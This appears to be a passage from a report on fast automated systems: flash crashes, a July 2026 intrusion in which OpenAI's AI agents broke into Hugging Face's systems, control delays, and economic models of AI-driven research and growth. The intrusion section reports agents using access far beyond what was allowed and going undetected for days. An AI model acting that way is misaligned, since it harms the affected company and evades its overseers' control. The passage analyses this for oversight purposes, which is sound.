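A pause in one market doesn't protect the others. Some individual stocks lost almost all their value that afternoon and others rose more than a thousandfold, so officials had to cancel trades later that day. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own brakes, which switched a stock from automatic trading to a slower auction for up to a minute or two. These brakes were triggered more often between 2:00 and 2:30, before the main fall, and didn't prevent it. Some people thought slowing one exchange while its competitors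 carried on had made matters worse, though Nanex rejected the idea that NYSE's brakes caused the crash.

Regulators later limited how far a price may move within a short time. These limits are meant to stop movements much larger than 0.8%, so the small crashes that were still common in 2014 and 2021 don't show that the limits failed. Slowing the market can also delay a recovery. Golub and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2010 crash that found that sweep orders sped up both the fall and the rebound.

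A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders to curb the race for outdated offers. If the exchange delays every message equally, the fastest firm still arrives first. The delay helps only when some messages are exempt, for example when traders can cancel an offer immediately but orders to accept it must wait. This protects traders who post offers, but it also lets them withdraw an offer that someone is already trying to accept.

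Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. A five-millisecond lead would help a firm only when news arrived in the last five milliseconds of a period, which is 5% of a tenth of a second. When news arrived earlier, several firms would reach the outdated offer in the same auction and have to outbid each other, so most of the gain from the news would go to the trader who had made the offer.

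Batch auctions would help less in a crash like the one in 2010. The main fall lasted four and a half minutes, long enough for about 2,700 auctions held a tenth of a second apart. The fund's program could have sold in every one, and people would have had no more time to work out what was happening.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

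METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them, or about 58 messages per agent. If the agents were active for the full three days, each sent a message roughly every 75 minutes, which a person could easily do. Together, they averaged one about every four seconds. These figures don't measure how fast any one agent worked, because the messages don't include everything the agents did, but they suggest that the number of agents mattered more than how quickly each one sent messages.

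The number of messages also slows down people trying to find out what happened. At 30 seconds per message, one investigator would need more than 580 hours to read them all, or almost 15 forty-hour weeks. A team could divide the reading and use software to search for the important parts, but someone would still have to judge whether the search had missed anything.

The intrusion lasted much longer than the crash of 2010 or Knight's failure, and the first findings came sooner:

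| Event | Length of the event | Time from its end to later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | 4.5 minutes for the main fall | 12 days to preliminary findings, 147 to the full report |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | 441 days to the SEC's penalty |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Up to 3 days | 3 days to disclosure, 7 to the identification of the agents |

Disclosing an intrusion or identifying whose agents were responsible takes less evidence than establishing a cause or imposing a penalty. In the two financial cases, the government took months to respond because lawyers and investigators had to agree on what had happened, and faster trading systems did not shorten that work.

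### When a controller is too slow

Sandberg explains such cases in general terms. A controller is anything that keeps a process within limits, such as a thermostat, a risk manager or a regulator. When the process changes faster than its controller can react, the system becomes unstable. If the controller becomes faster than the process again, stability returns.

Control theory makes this exact for a simple case. Suppose that a disturbance of size *x* grows at a rate *a* when nobody intervenes. A controller pushes back with strength *k*, but reacts to the size of the disturbance *τ* seconds ago:

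d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *τ*)

If the controller pushes too weakly, the disturbance keeps growing. If it pushes too hard, it is still correcting a disturbance that has already shrunk, and it drives the system too far the other way. A strength that avoids both problems exists only if

*aτ* < 1

The delay must be shorter than about 1.4 times the time the disturbance takes to double. If losses double every minute, a controller has to react within 87 seconds. A person who needs a second to react could in principle control anything that takes more than about 0.7 seconds to double.

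Knight's failure fits this account if the delay includes finding the fault as well as noticing it. Its staff could react within seconds, but they didn't know what to switch off, and the system was adding about 90,000 orders a minute. The 97 emails were a different problem, because they arrived before the first order and Knight had time to act on them but didn't. Faster reactions would not have helped unless someone had treated the emails as a warning.

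The crash of 2010 supports the claim that a fast enough controller can restore stability, though it is only one example. CME's system reacted far sooner than people could have agreed to stop trading. It worked by halting trading, which gave the slower human traders time to return, rather than by pushing the price back up. The same crash also shows that speed isn't enough if the response pushes the market in the wrong direction. High-frequency traders reacted faster than anyone else, and on the regulators' account their reactions made the fall worse.

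Sandberg's account is less useful for crashes that last less than a second, because the market as a whole usually stays stable even though no person can control them. Sometimes other programs act as the controller by quickly bringing the price back. If Braun and colleagues are right that a single large order causes many of these events, the price often moves in one sudden step, with no growing disturbance to control. Limiting the order before it reached the market would then help more than reacting faster afterwards.

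The intrusion at Hugging Face took days, so human reaction time can't explain why nobody identified the agents sooner. The delay came from a lack of information. This control gap could close without faster human reactions if a company's monitoring immediately showed which systems its agents were using.

### Why incidents can't give a rate

If an automatic limit stops a faulty program after 50 orders, the firm fixes the program and nobody writes a report. The public record therefore contains many failures of control and few successes, so it can't show what share of fast systems get out of control.

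The research on small crashes shows how large the error could be. Golub and colleagues deliberately chose the four months with the most events, which included the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who assumed those months were typical would expect about 92,500 events over the six years from 2006 to 2011. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520, a fifth as many. A single day can also distort the figures. A third of the events that Henrichs and colleagues found for 2021 happened on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. Of that day's 492 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares.

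For small crashes, researchers can correct this, because exchanges record every trade and anyone with the data can apply the same definition to quiet and busy days. Henrichs and colleagues' count for 2014 works out to about five events per stock per year. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. To estimate how often agents do what OpenAI's did in July 2026, researchers would need to know how many similar groups of agents companies have run, for how long and with what access, including the runs in which nothing happened.

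## Models of how faster thinking speeds up research

Researchers who study how faster thinking would speed up research often begin with a simple case, in which AI systems design the computers they run on. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. When AI systems first match human designers, the next doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so they fit the following two years of work into one year of clock time, the two after that into six months, and so on. The doublings take

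2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

of clock time, so speed would pass any finite level within four years. Each doubling still takes two years of thinking time, and only the clock time shrinks.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated when six future milestones in AI would arrive. According to an online summary with the same title, he assumed that there were 10,000 computer scientists, that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, and that the rate of this progress was proportional to the number of scientists. As computing gets cheaper, each dollar buys more machine scientists, who make computing cheaper still. On these assumptions, computing power per dollar becomes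 infinite 11 years after machine scientists first equal human ones in number.

In this calculation the number of researchers grows, while in Yudkowsky's the researchers get faster. Chalmers calls growth in their number a population explosion. He distinguishes both changes from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

### Testing the premises

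One premise is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson suggested on a mailing list that each improvement might be so much harder than the last that even smarter designers would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky answered that repeated doublings of computer power would outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling itself needed a more detailed argument.

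A small change to the sum shows how much depends on this. Suppose each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before. For *r* below 2, the doublings add up to

4 / (2 − *r*) years

With *r* = 1, this gives the original four years, and with *r* = 1.5 it gives eight. At *r* = 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. Above 2, progress slows even though the designers keep getting faster.

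The historical record suggests that *r* is above 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose across many industries while the progress from each unit of effort fell. But the paper points out that even when each improvement takes more work than the last, progress can speed up in calendar time if the work done per year grows faster than the work needed per improvement. In the formula, this happens when *r* is between 1 and 2.

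Another premise is that the whole design cycle speeds up with the designers. Suppose instead that three of the first 24 months are spent making and testing chips, and that this step always takes three months. Successive doublings of speed then take 24 months, 13.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching three months each. Speed would eventually grow 16-fold a year but never become infinite.

The argument also equates doubling computing power with doubling thinking speed. But Erdil calculates that new chips have raised throughput far more than serial speed, so cheaper computing lets people run many more copies of an AI researcher, each only slightly faster than before.

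Physical limits rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers accepts, but Sandberg's limit on switching still leaves room for a processor to become about 500,000 times faster, which is 19 doublings. If the other premises held, designers would reach that limit about four minutes before the four years were up.

Yudkowsky (1998) later gave up the scenario as a prediction and called it an illustration of positive feedback, because nothing justified assuming that doublings would continue forever or that AI systems would have the same doubling time as people. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, so trends in computing speed were a poor guide.

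More recent models mostly concern software. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as somebody finds it, without waiting for a factory. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops and describe the one in which AI systems improve AI software as the classic case. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this loop could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research.

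### One fast researcher or a hundred ordinary ones

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing to explain why 100 researchers may not produce 100 times as much as one. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many goods, but a research field that doubles all its inputs may only make the same discoveries twice, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing.

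A researcher who works 100 times as fast doesn't have this problem. Each day's work can build on the results of the day before, and nobody else is doing the same work at the same time. A simple formula expresses the difference:

output = *s* × *n*^*λ*

Here *s* is the serial speed of each researcher, *n* is the number of copies, and *λ* (lambda) is a number below 1 because parallel work overlaps. If *λ* is 0.5, making one researcher 100 times faster multiplies output by 100, while using 100 researchers at ordinary speed multiplies it by only ten. The formula assumes that the fast researcher never waits for anything. It also ignores the fact that new ideas get harder to find as research progresses. A fast researcher reaches the harder ideas after the same amount of work, but at an earlier date.

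Estimates of *λ* for AI research are little more than guesses. Greenblatt and Lifland's assumptions in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imply a *λ* of roughly 0.7 when an AI company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees, and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. A hundred times as many researchers would produce 25 times as much if *λ* were 0.7 and four times as much if it were 0.3.

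Trammell thinks that even a formula with a low *λ* overstates the speedup, since a large enough *n* still makes research arbitrarily fast. He imagines assigning ever more engineers to improve a robot factory's production line. No number of engineers will double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test improvements over several rounds. In AI research, many experiments consist of computations that must run in sequence. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each one.

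Trammell uses the term parallelization technology for whatever helps researchers divide up work and combine their results. AI systems may do this better than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and need no training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A single Einstein thinking 100 times faster would have the same weakness.

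In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves more slowly than both, automation may raise the rate of progress only once. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research.

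### Trading copies for speed

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between many copies and fast ones. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. By the rule for partly idle chips, the company can make each copy *k*² times faster if it accepts *k* times less throughput. The number of copies then falls by *k*³, and research output becomes

*s* *k*² × (*n* / *k*³)^*λ* = *s* *n*^*λ* × *k*^(2 − 3*λ*)

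This rises with *k* only if *λ* is below 2/3. The table gives research output as a multiple of its level before the trade:

| *λ* | *k* = 2 (4 times the speed, 1/8 of the copies) | *k* = 10 (100 times the speed, 1/1,000 of the copies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Greenblatt and Lifland's two exponents fall on either side of 2/3. If these exponents are right, a company with 200,000 AI researchers would gain by running fewer of them faster, but a company with 4,000 would not.

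Fixed delays soon make the trade worse. By Steinhardt's figures for Nvidia's A100, setting *k* to 2 makes each copy only 1.5 times faster, rather than four times, but still cuts the number of copies to an eighth. The trade is then worthwhile only if *λ* is below about 0.2. Faster communication between chips would therefore help research in which parallel work overlaps heavily, even if total throughput stayed the same.

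### Adding experiments

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so a fast thinker may have to wait for results. Economists often combine two such inputs in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other, like the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software work. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a company that minimises its costs will use *σ*% more thinking per experiment. *σ* is constant because it stays the same whatever the ratio of the two inputs.

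With *T* for thinking, *E* for experiments and equal weights, the pace of research is

(*T*^*ρ* / 2 + *E*^*ρ* / 2)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* (rho) is −1 and the formula simplifies to

2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*)

If both inputs start at 1 and only thinking increases, ten times as much thinking makes research 1.82 times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it 1.98 times as fast. Unlimited thinking could only double the pace.

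A slightly higher elasticity raises the ceiling enormously:

| Elasticity *σ* | *ρ* | Pace with 100 times the thinking | Pace with a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

At elasticities above 1, there is no ceiling either, and thinking can eventually replace experiments almost entirely. The ceiling also depends on the equal weights. If experiments had a weight of only a tenth, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be ten instead of two.

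### Borrowing a number from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that experiments and thinking are probably complements, which means *σ* is below 1. They said they knew of no good estimate of *σ* for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, software improvements alone could increase AI's efficiency less than tenfold before the acceleration died out.

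Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) replies to this argument. Davidson calculates that the manufacturing figure would limit software progress to about six times today's pace. He considers a limit below ten times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible if trillions of superintelligent researchers were at work, because they could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. He therefore thinks that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He infers this range from his judgement about the maximum speed-up, so, as he admits, the argument won't persuade someone who finds a low maximum plausible.

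His criticism of the borrowed figure is stronger. In most studies of labour and capital, the ratio between them changes by about a factor of two, while an AI company might increase its thinking a millionfold with the same chips. The studies also cover businesses that hired more workers, not ones whose workers became faster or smarter. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson suggests fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

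Davidson also questions whether the supply of experiments would stay fixed. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Someone who believes in the bottleneck could argue that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that these need more computing power as the models grow. He replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress in algorithms. But AI companies also hired researchers very quickly during that time, so we can't tell from this record what would have happened if only one input had changed.

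Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a large software explosion. He defines this as an improvement, within a year and without new hardware, equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. If companies use much more computing per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, computing and staff are good substitutes.

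This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling on the speedup. Whitfill and Wu then repeated it, but measured experiments by how many near-frontier training runs a company could carry out instead of by total computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking alone doesn't speed up research at all.

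The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. This suggests that computing can replace labour if we use the falling price of computing, but that companies couldn't do without it if we use the rising price of an experiment.

The data can't distinguish between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing every year. This puts the training figures on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit is unsurprising. A later estimate suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results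 if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether a software explosion is possible depends largely on the elasticity. When it is above 1, an explosion can happen if AI researchers become more numerous or efficient quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When it is below 1, better algorithms would have to make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

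### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland take a different approach. Instead of estimating an elasticity, they ask how much AI research would suffer if people were slower. They imagine three companies that each have 10 million H100-years of computing, which is the work 10 million H100 chips do in a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
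| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | None above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does 50 years of work in one year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, he argues, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra speed would stop helping right at today's human speed.

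The CES function can explain why slowing down thinking might hurt research more than speeding it up helps. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, cutting thinking to a fiftieth makes research 25 times slower, while increasing it 50-fold makes research only 1.96 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar case, a farmer with plenty of land who suffers badly from a drought but gains little from extra rain. They doubt that AI research works this way, because it has progressed with amounts of computing that have varied more than ten-million-fold since 2012. That history shows no sign of a narrow range in which labour and computing are in balance. This evidence is about total computing, though. It may not apply if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown in the same way.

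They also discuss other reasons why the two steps might differ. People accomplish little in a week because they need time to get started, which makes SlowCorp look worse than a company of slow thinkers would be. Having a few excellent researchers may matter more than having many researchers. To allow for overlap between parallel workers, the comparison makes SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger.

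The guess of a 20-fold speed-up can be checked against the earlier formulas. Fifty times the speed and 50 times the staff, with an exponent of 0.3 on staff, give about 160 times as much effective thinking. With equal weights, this speeds up research 13-fold at an elasticity of 1, sevenfold at 0.83 and less than twofold at 0.5. A 20-fold speed-up therefore requires an elasticity above 1, a larger weight on thinking or a substantial gain from better researchers. The comparison can't show whether any of these assumptions is true.

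### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A large one-time speed-up is different from progress that keeps accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress without growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI systems' ability to find them.

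Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become, in per cent, for each 1% increase in research effort
- the effect of capability on research effort, or how much a better model adds to that effort
- the effect of algorithms on capability, or how much more efficient algorithms improve the model.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. They set the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because both grew about threefold a year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each point increases research effort by at least 15%, because 0.065 points would add the 1% more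 effort needed for the next 1% gain in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for that remaining quantity, so they made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the increase works out to 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, so progress would slow without more people or chips.

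The true figure for that period is probably lower than 9%, since the staff poll is likely to overstate how much research sped up. If research actually sped up twofold, each point added only about 4%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research would have had to speed up roughly twelvefold. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point has been adding more as models improve, so the latest points could be closer to the threshold.

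The threshold itself is just as uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. Putting each into the same formula, with research effort still growing threefold a year, gives very different results:

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 18% |
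| 3-fold | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All methods | 13% |
| 10-fold | All methods | 7% |

At tenfold progress, 9% per point would be enough. But the research effort behind that progress was probably growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore holds for the values Cunningham and colleagues chose, but not for all published values.

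METR (2026), a note on the paper by two of its authors, describes the calculation as very loose and says that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. If a company needs two processes to train a model and AI systems can improve only one, the other will eventually account for nearly all the cost, and further improvements to the first will barely reduce the total. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, an algorithm that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, so AI could become much better at designing algorithms without improving as quickly at other economically useful work.

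Also, some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might run out of improvements they could use. Or they might find new improvements that work in smaller models, since they have had little reason to look for these while computing power was growing.

### Which numbers come from data

Most of the disagreement is about quantities that nobody has measured well:

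| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in parallel work, *λ* | 0.3 to 0.7 | Guess by Greenblatt and Lifland |
| Elasticity between thinking and computing | 2.58 | Estimate from 27 observations by Whitfill and Wu |
| Elasticity between thinking and near-frontier experiments | About 0 | The same 27 observations |
| Elasticity in manufacturing | 0.7 | Estimated, but for another industry |
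| *ρ* in AI research | −0.2 to 0 | Judgement by Forethought |
| Return to research | About 1 | Ratio of two estimated growth rates, with assumed spending shares |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 | Estimated from training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect |
| Effect of capability on research effort | 9% per point | Rough calculation from a staff survey |
| Growth in parallelization technology | Unknown | No estimate |

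Experiments could replace some of the guesses, and one already offers evidence on how much extra thinking helps. In a test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, AI agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but their progress didn't level off as quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence about later models.

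Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. This would measure *λ* directly if the agents' speed stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the elasticity by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive, so they also propose that companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

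## Models of growth when machines think fast but matter moves slowly

Faster research makes people richer only once somebody builds something with the results. Economists usually model output using three inputs: labour, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and ideas. They count an AI system that can do a person's job as an extra worker. One system at ten times human speed then counts the same as ten systems at human speed, so these models mostly ignore the limits on parallel work. The models differ mainly in which jobs the extra workers can do and how quickly capital can grow.

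World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive if output in one year is at least 30% above its previous record. At 30% a year, output would double every 2.6 years.

### The case for explosive growth

Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that countless people can use an idea, such as the chain rule in calculus, without using it up, but the more people share a building, the less space each has. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can therefore produce twice as much with existing ideas. They can also do more research, so by this argument output eventually more than doubles.

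For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when populations stopped growing in step with output. AI workers could restore it, because companies can build more of them out of what the economy produces. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth keeps accelerating if

*r* + *β* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, now for technology as a whole instead of AI algorithms, and *β* is the percentage by which output rises when capital, including AI workers, grows by 1%. They take *r* to be 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' work on how ideas get harder to find, so *β* has to exceed 0.68. *β* would be 1 if people could build more of everything that production needs, and lower if land or another fixed resource limited production.

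A separate calculation assumes no new ideas at all. If *s* is the share of output that people invest and *c* is the cost of an AI system that replaces one worker, growth exceeds 30% a year when

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and the common estimate that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, investing 20% of output would be enough, a rate Western countries have reached before. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, people would have to invest everything they produce. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of robot bodies.

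Automation could also cause a large one-time jump. Suppose machines do all but a share *f* of tasks almost for free, and people and equipment move to the tasks that remain. With *σ* as the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

If a tenth of tasks remain and *σ* is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, which would mean explosive growth even if it took 17 years. If a quarter remain and *σ* is a third, output rises only eightfold, and average annual growth would stay below 30% if the rise took more than eight years.

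Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They examined regulation, scarce land and energy, and slow investment, and judged each unlikely to prevent it. On investment, they point out that China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would be only twice as fast as its best years. This comparison favors their argument, because China could buy machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do.

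Even full automation doesn't always push growth past the 30% threshold. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes simulations by Korinek and Suh in which automating all work within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%.

### A simulation without robots

*GATE* (2025) describes a larger model, built by the research group Epoch AI. In it, people invest in chips and in research on hardware and software. They use part of the resulting computing power to train AI systems that can do more kinds of task, and the rest to run those systems as digital workers. The extra output pays for more chips. Growth is limited because building chips quickly costs more, and because tasks that haven't been automated hold back the rest. Tasks substitute poorly for one another in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

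*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, AI developers captured less of the value they created, and displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

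The model's dates are much less believable. Its default settings gave 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The same settings implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, called its assumptions about the cost of rapid expansion controversial.

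GATE also can't show what happens when thinking speeds up and physical work doesn't, because it doesn't distinguish between manual and mental tasks. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), lists among its limitations the assumption that AI systems without bodies can replace people at every task. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its growth rates too low.

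### Weak links

Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to weak links, tasks that act as bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

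(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software is about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all mental work at a third of the economy, and with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, doing it infinitely well would raise output by only 18%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's jump comes from the same kind of production function, but they let people and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/*f*. If everyone who now does mental work could help equally well with the other two-thirds of the economy, output would rise by almost 80% instead of 18%. An accountant who loses her job can't rewire a house the next day, but she might learn to. The short-run gain is therefore probably closer to the lower figure and the long-run gain closer to the higher one.

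In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, companies assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so companies gradually hand more tasks to them. They estimate that 87% of US productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950.

If AI continues that history, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

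For their historical estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated each year, a measurement they call heroic. Its answers imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If companies automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The paper is also a preliminary version from March 2026. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from July, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. Its author expects at least 30%, because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The two disagree about when machines will take over the slow tasks, many of which are physical.

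### Machines that build machines

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, which would be cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. After that, the limit on growth is how fast factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

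He estimates this from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If production methods stayed as they were in 2017, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no workers for extra factories. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives the details of the calculation and describes the one-year figure as in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one that Davidson and Hadshar published in 2025 for Forethought.

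Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. A simplified calculation, not Binder's own, shows why. Suppose that machines and factories can produce new ones at a rate of *a* times their own number per year, and that each new one takes *L* years to start working. What starts work today was ordered when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*)

The table gives the time the economy needs to double:

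| Delay before new capital works | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 8 (production ten times as fast) |
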